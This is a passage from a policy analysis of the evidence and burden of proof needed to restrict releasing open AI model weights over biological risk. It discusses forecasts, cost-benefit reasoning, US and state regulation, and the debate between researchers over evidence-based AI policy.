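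The agreement ended when Clancy included the end of civilization, for which the two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of about 140. In one version of the model, using the experts' forecasts, anyone who valued the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare would not want to speed up science. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold was vastly higher. The choice therefore depends on which group one believes and on how much one values the long-run future, a value judgment that can't be made by forecasting. Clancy puts the burden of proof on anyone who would replace the tournament's forecasts as the default estimate. This is a reasonable way to choose a number for a model, but it doesn't show that the number is good enough to justify a restriction.

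The cost-benefit rule can also conflict with a preponderance standard. For example, a precaution might break even at a yearly risk of 0.2%. Under Righetti's baseline estimate, the risk is probably lower, so a regulator who had to prove that it was higher would fail. But the mean of the estimate is about 0.35%, so the precaution's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

For a decision about whether to release weights, r × p has to be the risk that the release adds. The previous section's illustrative figures for this marginal risk ran from 0.06 to 1.36 percentage points. If an epidemic causes $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm from the release would be between $600 million and $13.6 billion. Estimates of what a single open release is worth to its users are no better established, so both sides of the inequality are uncertain.

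### What US policy has required for open weights

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI models with widely available weights, which an executive order from President Biden had required. The report considered whether the government should restrict such models, and concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them.

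The finding was evenhanded about the evidence, but in practice it favored release, because developers didn't need permission to publish weights and could keep doing so while neither side could prove its case. The NTIA had placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions, while proposing that the government help gather the evidence.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the administration's AI plan that July encouraged open models. Government researchers still test open models, which was part of the NTIA's proposal, and they tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. They have no fixed threshold at which a bad result would stop a release.

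Some companies have reversed the burden of proof for their own closed models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later.

"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger for a precaution when an unnecessary precaution does little harm. If a filter proves unnecessary, some biologists will have had harmless questions refused, and the company can loosen it. For an open model, the precaution may be to withhold the weights, which prevents all the uses people would have made of them. The trigger would also apply more often as models improved. Models already do so well on many biology tests that a score can't rule out much, and a laboratory trial big enough to rule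 out more would need hundreds of people. Still, gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold in the company's worst-case tests, so a developer can sometimes meet this burden of proof.

The thresholds mix up the size of a harm with its probability. Righetti values the increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year in the main AI scenario at about $100 billion, a figure that already includes the low probability of an epidemic, and concludes that it would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". At the same value per life, a single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would come to about $22 trillion and would pass the threshold no matter how unlikely it was. A company that looks only at the size of the harm will therefore count nearly any biological capability as severe. Righetti recommends only that a model this capable would probably need some targeted safeguards.

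California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish how they assess such risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before publishing its weights. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have come closer by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which had not become law by December 2026, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a new drug.

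### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may impose rules that prove useless or harmful, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

Researchers who emphasize the drawbacks of acting too early want proof of marginal risk. Peppin and colleagues, including Kapoor and Bommasani, reviewed the public evidence in late 2024 and concluded that it did not support popular fears about AI and biology. They want researchers to study every step from intention to release of a pathogen, with proper comparison groups. They also warn governments against requiring tests that lack a sound theory or method. That warning is fair, since a badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe or a safe one look dangerous.

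The evidence they relied on was weak both for and against an effect. The two studies that compared AI with the internet and reported their sample sizes had 45 and 100 participants. With so few participants, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none, and Peppin and colleagues note that the studies did not rule out a larger effect from future models.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can delay action indefinitely. They point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies that called for more research while the harm continued. The evidence is also skewed, because companies decide which tests to run and publish, and researchers study harms that are easy to measure more than harms without precedent. They mostly recommend regulation that produces evidence, such as requirements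 to register powerful models, report incidents and give outside auditors access.

The tobacco comparison is limited because researchers already had strong statistical evidence that smoking kills by the time the industry was funding doubt. The evidence that open models raise the risk of an epidemic is much weaker. The comparison is more useful for explaining why the side that controls the evidence should not also benefit from a lack of it. A developer has the model first and can test it before release, so it makes sense for the developer to at least run the tests.

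The two camps overlap. Casper is also a co-author of the paper by Peppin and colleagues, and Bommasani was a lead writer of a 2025 report for the governor of California that accepted forms of evidence other than observed harm. The report's example was that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The same reasoning applies to the severity of an epidemic, which is known from many past epidemics, but not to the disputed question of how much more likely open weights make one.

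Much of the dispute comes from confusing two meanings of "demonstrated marginal risk." One is a well-designed trial showing that a model helps novices more than the internet does, which researchers can provide and have begun to. The other is proof that a release made an epidemic more likely, which nobody can provide before the epidemic and perhaps not afterward. A government that required this second kind of proof would never restrict anything on these grounds.

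### Matching the evidence to the decision

Forecasts are strong enough for some decisions and too weak for others. The difference lies mainly in what happens if they are wrong.

| Decision | Cost if the forecast is too high | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting research priorities | Some wasted grants | Forecasts, including a rough ranking of risks |
| Monitoring and testing | Staff time, some delay | Forecasts and a plausible route to harm |
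| Reversible safeguards | Money and inconvenience until someone repeals them | Forecasts, plus evidence that the safeguard works |
| A ban on releasing weights | The lost benefits of openness | A measured gain in skill and an estimate of what the release itself adds |

Nobody bears much of a burden of proof in decisions about research funding, because the money will be spent on some research regardless. A rough ranking is often enough. The department's bioterrorism ranking had faults, but it mostly agreed with the results of a different method. Disagreement among forecasters can also be a reason to fund research on the questions that divide them.

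Monitoring is also cheap, and it supplies evidence that policymakers would need to justify a stricter measure later. For open models, most monitoring has to happen before release or without the developer's help. Governments can test weights in advance, DNA companies can report suspicious orders, and hospitals can watch for unusual outbreaks.

Reversible safeguards cost more, but a legislature can give them an expiry date and renew them only if the evidence still supports them. Screening DNA orders is a good candidate because it works against attackers whichever model they use, so the case for it doesn't depend on the gap between open and closed models. However, the 2025 survey didn't measure its effect separately.

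A ban on release needs the most evidence, partly because it imposes the greatest burden and partly because existing forecasts don't address it. If a regulator cited the forecast rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, a court reviewing the ban for arbitrariness could fairly ask how a figure for all language models justifies banning the release of one company's weights.

The government or the developer can also delay a release, which keeps both options open. Suppose a release would bring $5 billion in benefits, and its expected harm is equally likely to be $1 billion or $10 billion. Releasing now would lose $500 million on average, and never releasing would gain nothing. Now suppose researchers could find out which harm figure is right in six months, and the delay would reduce the benefits by $500 million. The developer would then release the model only if the lower figure was right, for a net gain of $3.5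 billion half the time, or $1.75 billion on average.

The delay is worthwhile only if the study can distinguish between the two cases. A trial like the one in 2025, whose results were consistent with both a moderate gain and a loss, might not do so, and the regulator would then face the same choice six months later. A law that allows such a delay should therefore specify the study, the result that would justify a ban, and the date on which the developer may publish if the study is inconclusive.
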